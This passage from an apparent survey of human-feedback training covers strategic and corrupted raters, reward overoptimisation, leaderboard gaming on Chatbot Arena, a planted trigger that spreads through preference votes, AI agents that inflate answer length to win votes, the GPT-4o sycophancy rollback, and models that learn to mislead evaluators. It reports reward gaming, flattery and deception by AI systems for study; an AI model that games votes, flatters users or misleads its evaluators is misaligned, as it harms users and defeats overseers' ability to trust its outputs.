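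Payments could in principle separate sincere raters from liars. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges people for the harm their reports do to others. In the example, switching from a blunt model to an evasive one leaves the four other raters worse off by 2 units each, so the fifth would owe 8. A rater with a true weight of −6 gains 12 from the switch and would pay, while one with a true weight of −1 gains only 2 and wouldn't. But this requires putting a money value on the model's behaviour and billing people whom the developer normally pays, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. The survey also covers peer-prediction schemes, which pay for truthful opinions when there is no known right answer, but these only work on raters who want the money more than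 they want to change the model.

### Corrupted labels

A separate line of research covers how to train well when some labels are wrong, whether through carelessness or sabotage. It usually assumes a limit on the number of bad labels, and the goal is to recover the model that clean labels would have produced. Strategic raters pose a different problem because they respond to incentives, so a new aggregation rule changes how they vote. Their votes also may not look wrong, since a sincere person with unusual tastes could have cast all of them.

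Random errors are easier to handle than deliberate ones, and researchers have tested repairs for them on language models. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports training reward models on a public Anthropic dataset with some of the votes swapped at random. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers fell by half when 16% of the votes were swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. In *CompassDPO* (2026), every method got worse as the share of randomly flipped training labels rose from zero to 30%, but methods designed for noise got worse more slowly.

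*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that gives suspicious votes less weight. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way, with 30% of its labels flipped, won 55.1% of comparisons against one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. At most half of the votes the method flagged had been flipped, so its success doesn't mean it can reliably identify bad votes. The original labels may also contain errors. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, 2025) reports that removing suspected mislabels from the same Anthropic dataset improved the results of several training methods.

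Consistently biased raters are harder to correct for than raters who make random errors. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict simulated raters' scores from those of ten AI judges. It performed fairly well when 30% of the raters added random noise, but much worse when half of them consistently scored too high or too low, or avoided extreme scores. The experiment didn't train a policy on the predicted scores. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that deliberate feedback from one user can change what a preference-tuned language model tells everyone.

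The guarantees against deliberate corruption hold only when a small share of the labels is bad. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) proves that its method recovers the true reward if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A group that always supplies 20% of the labels breaks that condition. The method also made rewards more robust in tests on language models. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) allows the number of bad comparisons to grow in proportion to the data. For Bradley–Terry preferences, however, its theorem covers corruption in fewer than about one in 1,000 of each answer's comparisons, although the method coped with severe corruption in experiments.

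Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a way to limit the damage from flipped labels without trying to identify them. In a simplified policy, where the log-odds between two answers are linear in their features, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by an amount that depends only on how different the answers are. The developer can therefore calculate the potential damage before training starts. If an attacker can flip at most K labels, the method drops the K pairs that could do the most damage, and a softer version gives them less weight instead. The researchers prove a limit on how far the result can differ from the result of training on clean labels. They tested the method on three preference datasets, mainly with these simplified policies and in a preliminary way with small nonlinear ones. A drawback is that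 the method discards the comparisons between the most dissimilar answers even when nobody has tampered with them.

All these defences work only if the manipulators are a minority. If three of the five raters report −6 for directness, the median is −6. If a developer fills a panel with people who want to steer the model, the manipulators are the majority, and a method that discounts unusual votes may discount the honest ones.

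## What repeated rounds add

A biased or dishonest panel can change a model in a single round, but developers usually go back to their evaluators several times, as Meta did for both Llama 2 and Llama 3. New rounds help limit overoptimisation, but they also give developers more chances to pick a checkpoint that the panel happened to like, which makes the panel less reliable as a test. Since raters usually compare only answers that the model wrote, a pattern in those answers can also influence the votes and grow stronger in later rounds.

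### When the score rises and quality falls

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would take an enormous number of votes, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead of humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's votes, optimised a policy against each proxy, and used the gold model's scores as the measure of the resulting answers' real quality.

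They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. (This β is not the weight on the KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero, the starting policy's quality, at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. The proxy score keeps rising after quality peaks, so a developer who watches only that score won't see the decline.

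If α = 1 and β = 0.25 in an invented case, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, and returns to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy, so it's easier to overdo in practice.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping early, with no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given KL distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Methods that train directly on votes, without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality.

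Gao and colleagues trace the two constants to different errors. Part of a proxy's error behaves like random noise, so choosing high scores partly means choosing answers whose errors happened to raise their scores. This lowers α, and quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. The β term comes mostly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

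### What fresh votes repair

New votes on the latest answers should mainly help with the second kind of error. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if developers split the same total distance into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting the training into k rounds adds a gain of βd log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount, while the error in α is unchanged. The derivation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left testing this result experimentally to others.

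Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), the policy had 410 million, and most of the proxies had 70 million. In each of four rounds, they used the gold model to judge the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They repeated nearly every set-up with eight random seeds.

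After a single round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even beyond that point, as long as each round restarted from the original model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Pooling the votes from every round worked best, but by the fourth round this also gave the reward model four times as much data. A reward model trained only on the latest round's votes, with no more data than in the first round, also avoided the collapse, so fresh votes seem to help on their own. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the newest one, at least when the models were small.

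More votes of the same kind bring sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much real quality a developer can gain from M comparisons with a KL budget of K. The gain grows roughly like this:

√min(log M, K)

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they give no information about the rest. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N answers lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. The KL budget should grow with log M, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising it by only about 0.7.

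Aouad and colleagues tested this with votes from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score, although a plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest proxy. They collected all the votes in advance, on responses from one fixed policy, so the result doesn't rule out a bigger gain from votes on successive versions of a model.

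These gold models didn't simulate raters who tire, change their minds or vote strategically, so the results are probably better than human panels would produce. The experiments also define quality as whatever the gold model prefers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't cover a second gap, between the labels and what people want. Repeated rounds can't make a panel more like the users, although they can make a reward model better at predicting that panel's preferences.

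### Where each round starts

A new round can start from the original fine-tuned model or from the policy from the last round. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original was the most robust choice. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, and its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth. The long training had also made its answers less varied, so later rounds had few different answers to learn from.

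Restarting discards the previous policy's progress, so each policy can improve only as much as one round of training allows. A compromise is to start from a blend of the previous round's starting and trained weights. With this method, results improved steadily over the rounds and were better with a larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

The starting point also affects how much power a narrow majority on the panel gets. Suppose the panel splits 52 to 48 in favour of answer A over answer B, the original model gives each answer half the time, and the weight on the KL penalty is 0.1. After one round of ideal training, the model gives A 69% of the time. That share stays at 69% after four rounds if every round restarts from the original model and uses it as the reference. If each round instead starts from the previous policy and measures KL from there, the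 odds of A grow by the same factor each round, and its share rises to 83% after two rounds and 96% after four. A group that wants to steer a model therefore gains more from repeated rounds when developers keep moving the reference.

### Choosing the best of ten

Developers who choose a checkpoint by its votes also select for luck. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints that are all as good as a reference model, and collects 250 votes comparing each with the reference. Each checkpoint's true win rate is 50%, and the standard error of its measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 250), or 3.2 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the checkpoint with the most wins should show a win rate of about 54.9%.

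A single checkpoint would reach that figure by luck only about 6% of the time, so the result looks convincing to anyone who doesn't know about the other nine checkpoints. In a new set of 250 votes, the winner's expected score would be back at 50%. Quadrupling the votes on every checkpoint would halve the exaggeration.

Choosing this way works when the checkpoints really differ. If their true win rates also vary with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the winner's measured win rate should be about 56.9% and its true rate about 53.4%, so half of its apparent lead is real. In general, the real share of the lead is the variance in true quality divided by the total variance, including noise. Gao and colleagues use the same formula for noise in a proxy reward.

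### Reusing a held-out panel

A statistician can correct for the choice among ten checkpoints because all ten existed before anyone voted. Feedback rounds are harder to correct for because developers use each round's scores to decide what to train next. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the formal study of this problem. Their follow-up, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), explains that a test set gives a reliable estimate only if the model is independent of it, and a model built in response to earlier test scores no longer is. Such a model can fit the test set without ever training on it, which is called adaptive overfitting.

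*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how entrants can exploit repeated feedback in a machine-learning competition where they guess hidden yes-or-no labels and see their scores. An entrant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that scored better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. Each set kept matches slightly more than half of the hidden labels, and the vote combines these small advantages. With k submissions and n hidden labels, the final entry beats chance on those labels by an amount proportional to √(k/n). In a simulation with 4,000 labels used for the public leaderboard and 8,000 others held back, the final entry did well on the leaderboard labels but no better than chance on the rest.

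Their remedy is to publish a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best, and otherwise to repeat the old one. The worst-case error then grows only with the cube root of log k. Dwork and colleagues propose an alternative, Thresholdout, which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns nothing else about the held-out score. If they aren't, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and uses one unit of a fixed budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

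A developer could adapt these ideas to a panel by checking whether the held-out raters roughly agree with the training raters, instead of looking at exact win rates every time. But the guarantees hold only if the held-out data are a random sample of the relevant population. If the panel was chosen for its severity, either method would give a valid estimate of the panel's approval, which may still be far from users' approval.

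Overfitting is usually milder than in the worst case. When Blum and Hardt reanalysed 1,785 submissions to a real competition on predicting photo quality, they found little overfitting, and their method produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary method. They suggest that people already follow something like their method if they use test data only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best. An automated process that reacts to every small change in the panel's scores would be closer to the attack.

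### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Researchers and companies have argued publicly over this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data covering about two million votes and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and could publish only the result they liked best. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. The conference version of the paper describes one provider that tested 27 variants and then released a model that ranked second.

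Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, without telling the site's operators, to see how much luck could affect a score. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. That is right, but a company that publishes only the higher score still gains from the noise. LMArena also rejects the charge of favouritism and says any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for.

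The size of the gain is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains from their simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 variants but about 50 from testing 20. LMArena objects that they chose the spread between simulated variants arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the effect disappears as new votes arrive.

If the variants are equally good, the arithmetic from the ten-checkpoint example supports LMArena's figure. The best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each should show a win rate of about 52.1%, a gain of roughly 14 points on the site's scale. A gain of 50 or 100 points from that many votes would require voters to actually like some variants more than others. Private testing would then have found a model that voters like better, which LMArena considers a benefit.

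Whether other people benefit depends on how much they have in common with the site's voters. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data, with 0%, 30% and 70% coming from the site. On ArenaHard, a test made from the site's prompts, the three versions had win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% against a Llama model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

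The experiment shows that training on one audience's material can double a model's success on that audience's questions without making it more knowledgeable. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't measure what would happen on the live site. The flat MMLU scores also don't prove that other users gained nothing, because MMLU doesn't measure whether people like a model's answers.

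Both sides had something at stake, since most of the people who wrote the paper worked for Cohere, which submits models to the site. After the dispute, LMArena said it would mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. This should remove most of the luck from the score, but companies can still select for the tastes of the site's voters, because the new votes come from the same kind of people.

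### When the model's own answers skew the votes

Raters can only vote for answers they are shown, and their votes don't record their reasons. Suppose they value a good answer at 2 points more than a poor one and dislike needless mentions of AI by half a point. If the model mentions AI only in its good answers, those answers lead by 1.5 points and win 82% of the votes against the poor ones. A reward model trained on those votes may learn to reward mentions of AI, even though raters dislike them.

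In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model with this flaw. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers kept the best and worst answers to each prompt as a pair.

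In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12%, only the rejected one did. For human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. But when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings still scored the answer with "AI" higher in 77% of such matched pairs.

Training on these votes made the word far more common. The table also includes several variations on the experiment.

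| Set-up | Answers with "AI" before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning or DPO | 19% | 100% |
| Best of 16 answers | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 16, no trigger phrase needed | 45% | 97% |
| Best of 16, "AI" answers only slightly better | 11% | 33% |
| Ordinary Qwen model, reward model from the skewed votes | 10% | 21% |
| Ordinary Llama model, reward model from the skewed votes | 11% | 15% |

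When answers with and without the word were about equally good, the word didn't spread. Hahm and colleagues also produced the effect with sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Nike, and statements about self-preservation. The last two rows of the table show that skewed votes can also affect models without the built-in flaw, though much less strongly. In another test, the word spread through best-of-n sampling even when just 5% of the vote data followed the pattern.

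Unbiased reward models didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried four independent ones that scored answers without "AI" higher in matched pairs, but best-of-n sampling still made the word more common. The flawed model produced few good answers without the word, so selecting for quality also selected for the word.

Hahm and colleagues then tried repeated rounds, pooling all the votes and restarting from the initial model each time. This method had worked best for Wolf and colleagues, but here the initial model had the flaw, so each restart brought it back. Use of the word spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and by the fifth, training had largely stopped promoting it, but answer quality also improved more slowly.

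The delay occurred because the new votes compared answers from the previous round's best model, nearly all of which contained "AI". When both answers in a pair contain the word, it doesn't affect which one wins, just as a severe rater's uniform deduction doesn't. The new votes therefore diluted the old bias but did not train the reward model to treat the word as unwanted.

Three reward-modelling methods designed to resist misleading patterns had a similar trade-off. With WARM, the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons with the initial model, but every answer contained the word. With InfoRM and RRM, the word peaked at 59% and 67% of answers, but the win rate reached only 64% and 70%. The researchers also built a detector to find two separate clusters of answers with different rewards. It often identified the trigger phrase, but its false-positive rate was 56%.

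Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between the word and quality, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. Milder links seem plausible, since a model's better answers may also tend to be longer or more confident. According to the project page for *Alignment Tampering*, prevention probably requires separating quality from the unwanted behaviour when generating answers, collecting votes or optimising. One way is to show raters pairs that differ only in the suspicious feature, including answers the model wouldn't have written by itself.

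### Repairing a reward model and wearing out a panel

New votes can correct a reward model because they cover the answers the policy now gives. The same raters can provide these votes in every round, provided their judgment stays steady and the paired answers still differ in ways that matter. The standard is stricter for a panel used as a test, because its scores must be independent of the decisions that produced the model. The panel loses some of that independence every time developers act on its scores.

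Asking the same people to vote again removes only part of the bias in a winning checkpoint's score. New votes remove the luck that helped it win, but if developers have spent six rounds choosing what these people like, the new votes will still reflect how well the model fits their tastes. Human raters might also tire or grow used to the model's style over the rounds, which experiments can't show when a gold model stands in for the raters.

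Developers can keep a test panel reliable for longer by consulting it less often, or by using separate groups of people for training, choosing checkpoints and the final test. In the ten-checkpoint example, 500 votes on the winning checkpoint from people who had no part in training or selection would have a standard error of 2.2 points. If those people were a fair sample of users, developers could also see whether users share the first panel's tastes.

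## What models have learned from people's votes

Experiments with gold reward models can't show what a language model learns from people. The studies with people used ordinary raters and users, not adversarially selected panels. Even so, some of the models learned habits their developers didn't want.

A retrained model could win more votes with or without giving better answers, and the vote count would look the same either way. Suppose a home baker asks a model why a loaf didn't rise, and the model's answer loses the vote. After retraining, the model could win the next vote by correctly working out that the yeast was dead. It could also win by repeating the old answer at three times the length with headings and bullet points (presentation), praising the baker's technique (flattery), or blaming the flour and citing an invented statistic (a misleading answer).

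### Ten agents and their voters

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the whole job of turning a pretrained model into an assistant. Each agent ran on a different commercial or open model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and all started from the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model. Each had up to six days and 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to choose data, write training code and pick a checkpoint. Their instructions were to build the strongest model possible and didn't mention safety.

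People at a language-modelling conference in San Francisco and online then compared the ten models. A visitor asked a question, read two anonymous answers, and voted for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". On the third day, the researchers added NVIDIA's own finished assistant, built from the same base model, as a reference. They removed votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers, which left 1,291.

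In the second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its model, with the questions, both answers and the votes. The researchers didn't point out any patterns. The agent then had three more days and about 500 GPU-hours, and a new arena compared the ten retrained models with NVIDIA's assistant. This was in effect one feedback round, except that an AI agent decided what to do with the votes.

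According to the agents' own write-ups, four of them turned the votes into preference pairs, and four trained their models to imitate the winning answers, including their rivals'. The agent running on GPT-6 Astra wrote 76 corrected answers of its own. The one running on MiniMax M3.1 Flash didn't train on the votes.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

In the first arena, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

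Huang and colleagues therefore used style control, which adds a term for presentation to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(ln 10 · (r_A − r_B) + γ · z)

Here σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and r_A and r_B are the two models' ratings. The list z describes how the answers differ in length and in the number of list items, headers and bold phrases, and γ gives each difference a weight. The researchers divide the difference in length by the total length, so 508 tokens (word fragments) against 61 gives (508 − 61) / (508 + 61) = 0.79, and then rescale the result by how much it varies across all the comparisons. They estimate the weights and the ratings from the same votes. On the published scale, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to get 64% of the votes when the two answers have the same style.

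The estimated weight on length was 0.17 in the first arena and 0.39 in the second. At a weight of 0.39, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival has a 60% chance of beating it. List items mattered more than length in the first arena, with a weight of 0.29, though all these estimates are uncertain. Without the adjustment, NVIDIA's assistant led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 to 1,161. With it, the two were about level, with the agent-trained model at 1,095 and NVIDIA's assistant at 1,094.

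Style control can't show why longer answers win. A long answer may include a useful step that the short one leaves out, and the adjustment then takes away credit for it. The adjustment also corrects only the rating, so a model trained on the winning answers still learns to write at length.

### What changed after the votes

The table shows how each model changed between the two stages. The gap is the model's style-adjusted rating minus that of NVIDIA's assistant, so a positive change means the model caught up or moved further ahead. Benchmark progress is the share of the distance from the base model to NVIDIA's assistant that the model had covered, using the median of 12 tests. The last column gives the score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests.

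| Agent | Median answer (tokens) | Change in gap | Change in benchmark progress | Harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61 → 508 | +172 | +4 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326 → 322 | +98 | +1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 342 → 460 | +68 | −18 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 269 → 375 | +60 | +3 | 31.4 → 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 358 → 382 | +45 | +3 | 43.6 → 36.2 |
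| Grok 4.7 | 454 → 401 | +10 | −1 | 34.4 → 32.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 523 → 414 | +9 | −2 | 1.2 → 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519 → 305 | +6 | +11 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 394 → 468 | −13 | 0 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 335 → 322 | −14 | +4 | 1.2 → 0.3 |

Eight of the ten models improved relative to NVIDIA's assistant, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. All ten gaps depend on the assistant's rating, so that count is weaker evidence than it looks. In the first arena, the 95% interval for the assistant's rating was 990 to 1,200. If its true rating there was 28 points below the estimate, the median gain disappears.

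The 172-point gain is too large to dismiss this way. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from last among the ten to third, and its median answer became more than eight times as long. Without style control it gained 305 points, and the 133-point difference is the estimated effect of presentation. Some of the remaining 172 points probably reflect real improvement. In the first arena, a fifth of this model's answers were shorter than 150 characters, which is often too short to be useful. Its score on a programming test also rose from 14.9 to 26.9, although its median benchmark progress rose by only 4 points.

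Answer length can't explain all of the gains, because the model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points while its answers stayed the same length. Ranking the models by change in length and by change in gap gives a correlation of 0.61, just short of the roughly 0.65 needed to rule out chance with ten models. The correlation between changes in the gap and changes in benchmark progress was −0.19, which is too weak to show a trade-off or to let an agent predict one measure from the other.

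The model trained by GPT-6 Astra made the most progress on benchmarks, and its answers became 41% shorter. With style control, it stayed level with NVIDIA's assistant, but without style control it fell 72 points further behind. In an extra round of voting between the leading models, NVIDIA's assistant won 39 of its 65 comparisons with this model and lost 18. A developer who looked only at raw votes might have rejected the more capable version.

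The agents' records show them learning both to serve people and to fit the raters. Huang and colleagues found that agents identified and worked on real faults, such as incomplete answers, needless refusals, repetition and answers that stopped too early. But one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and its training answers to encourage longer replies. Another chose prompts and checkpoints using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as length alone. The researchers found no sign that any agent had tried to persuade voters or tamper with the arena.

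### What the votes can't explain

Harmful compliance rose from 2.6 to 24.5 in the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the agent that didn't train on its votes. Among the nine models whose agents did use their votes, no score on this test rose by more than half a point, and three fell by at least 7 points. The MiniMax case shows that people can come to like a model more while it becomes less safe, but it doesn't show that their votes caused the change.

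The same model's 18-point fall on benchmarks is partly due to formatting. On a science test that requires a final line with the chosen letter, it left out that line in 1,435 of its 1,584 answers, up from 80 in the first stage. A different model, trained by MiMo-V2.6-Pro on preference pairs from the votes, dropped from 84.7 to 56.5 on a test of social bias. It became more likely to name a person when the question gave no basis for choosing one. Each agent had only one run, so it's impossible to tell whether the votes were the cause.

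The MiniMax agent's model gained 68 points, the third-largest improvement, without any training on votes, so extra training time may explain much of what the other models gained. Testing this properly would require giving some agents three more days without votes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In RSI Arena, a few hundred comparisons shaped each experimental model. OpenAI used feedback from the public to update GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had to withdraw the update within days.

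OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of them was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

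An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points below. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.22 points. With β at 0.1 and equal odds at the start, the ideal trained policy gives the candid answer 90% of the time. If the two signals have equal weight, the candid answer trails by 0.1 points and the policy gives it only 27% of the time, although neither signal has changed.

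Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test (a trial on a small share of real users) people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for it. The company trusted the positive numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

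The A/B test used fresh raters who were real users, but OpenAI measured their immediate approval, through the same thumbs buttons, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A test like this misses a fault that most people enjoy at first. The few testers who had misgivings were experienced designers who knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave. Their reaction is a good argument for having some demanding judges, but only if the developer acts on their complaints even when they are vague.

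OpenAI first softened the behaviour by changing the system prompt, then restored the previous version of the model. It promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and, in its first account, promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It is still uncertain how much of the damage came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without that signal.

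*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a similar signal, the "Love" reactions that users gave to a chatbot's replies. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate of these reactions among live users. Although the model predicts approval well, the paper recommends using it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because on its own it would mostly favour a positive tone.

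### How people rate flattery

Controlled experiments support OpenAI's suspicion that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

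The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers set up to be either sycophantic or not.

| | Written dilemmas | Live chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
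| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments. In the live chat and one of the written experiments, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received a sycophantic one.

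Whether the reply was warm or machine-like had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did whether they believed it came from a person or an AI. The effect of sycophancy seems to come from what the reply endorses, so correcting for length and formatting wouldn't remove it. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

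Training could magnify this preference, as it does other narrow majorities. In the live chat, the sycophantic model scored 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. The published confidence interval implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random score for the sycophantic model would beat a random score for the other model 59% of the time. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, an ideal policy trained on a 59–41 vote gives the flattering answer about 97% of the time. This conversion is rough, since each participant rated only one model rather than choosing between two.

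Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, so the experiments show which replies people rated higher but not how training on those ratings would change a model. They mostly measured what participants intended to do, soon after a single conversation. They also compared endorsement only with disapproval, because participants tended to read neutral replies as endorsements. Some of the higher ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for praise.

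The raters in these experiments had a stake in the answer or imagined that they did, unlike the Reddit users, who had decided against the poster. Paid annotators reading someone else's conversation might be harder to sway than the user who took part in it, so outsiders could be better judges of personal advice than the people asking for it. The experiments don't test this, because nobody outside the conflict rated the replies.

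### Wrong answers that people accept

Besides flattering people, a model can win their approval by making a wrong answer look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training teaches models to do this. They used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

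The training rewards stood in for human approval. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's earlier judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because they had seen people rely on a few simple tests of their own. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code.

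| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories: earlier judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs: two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

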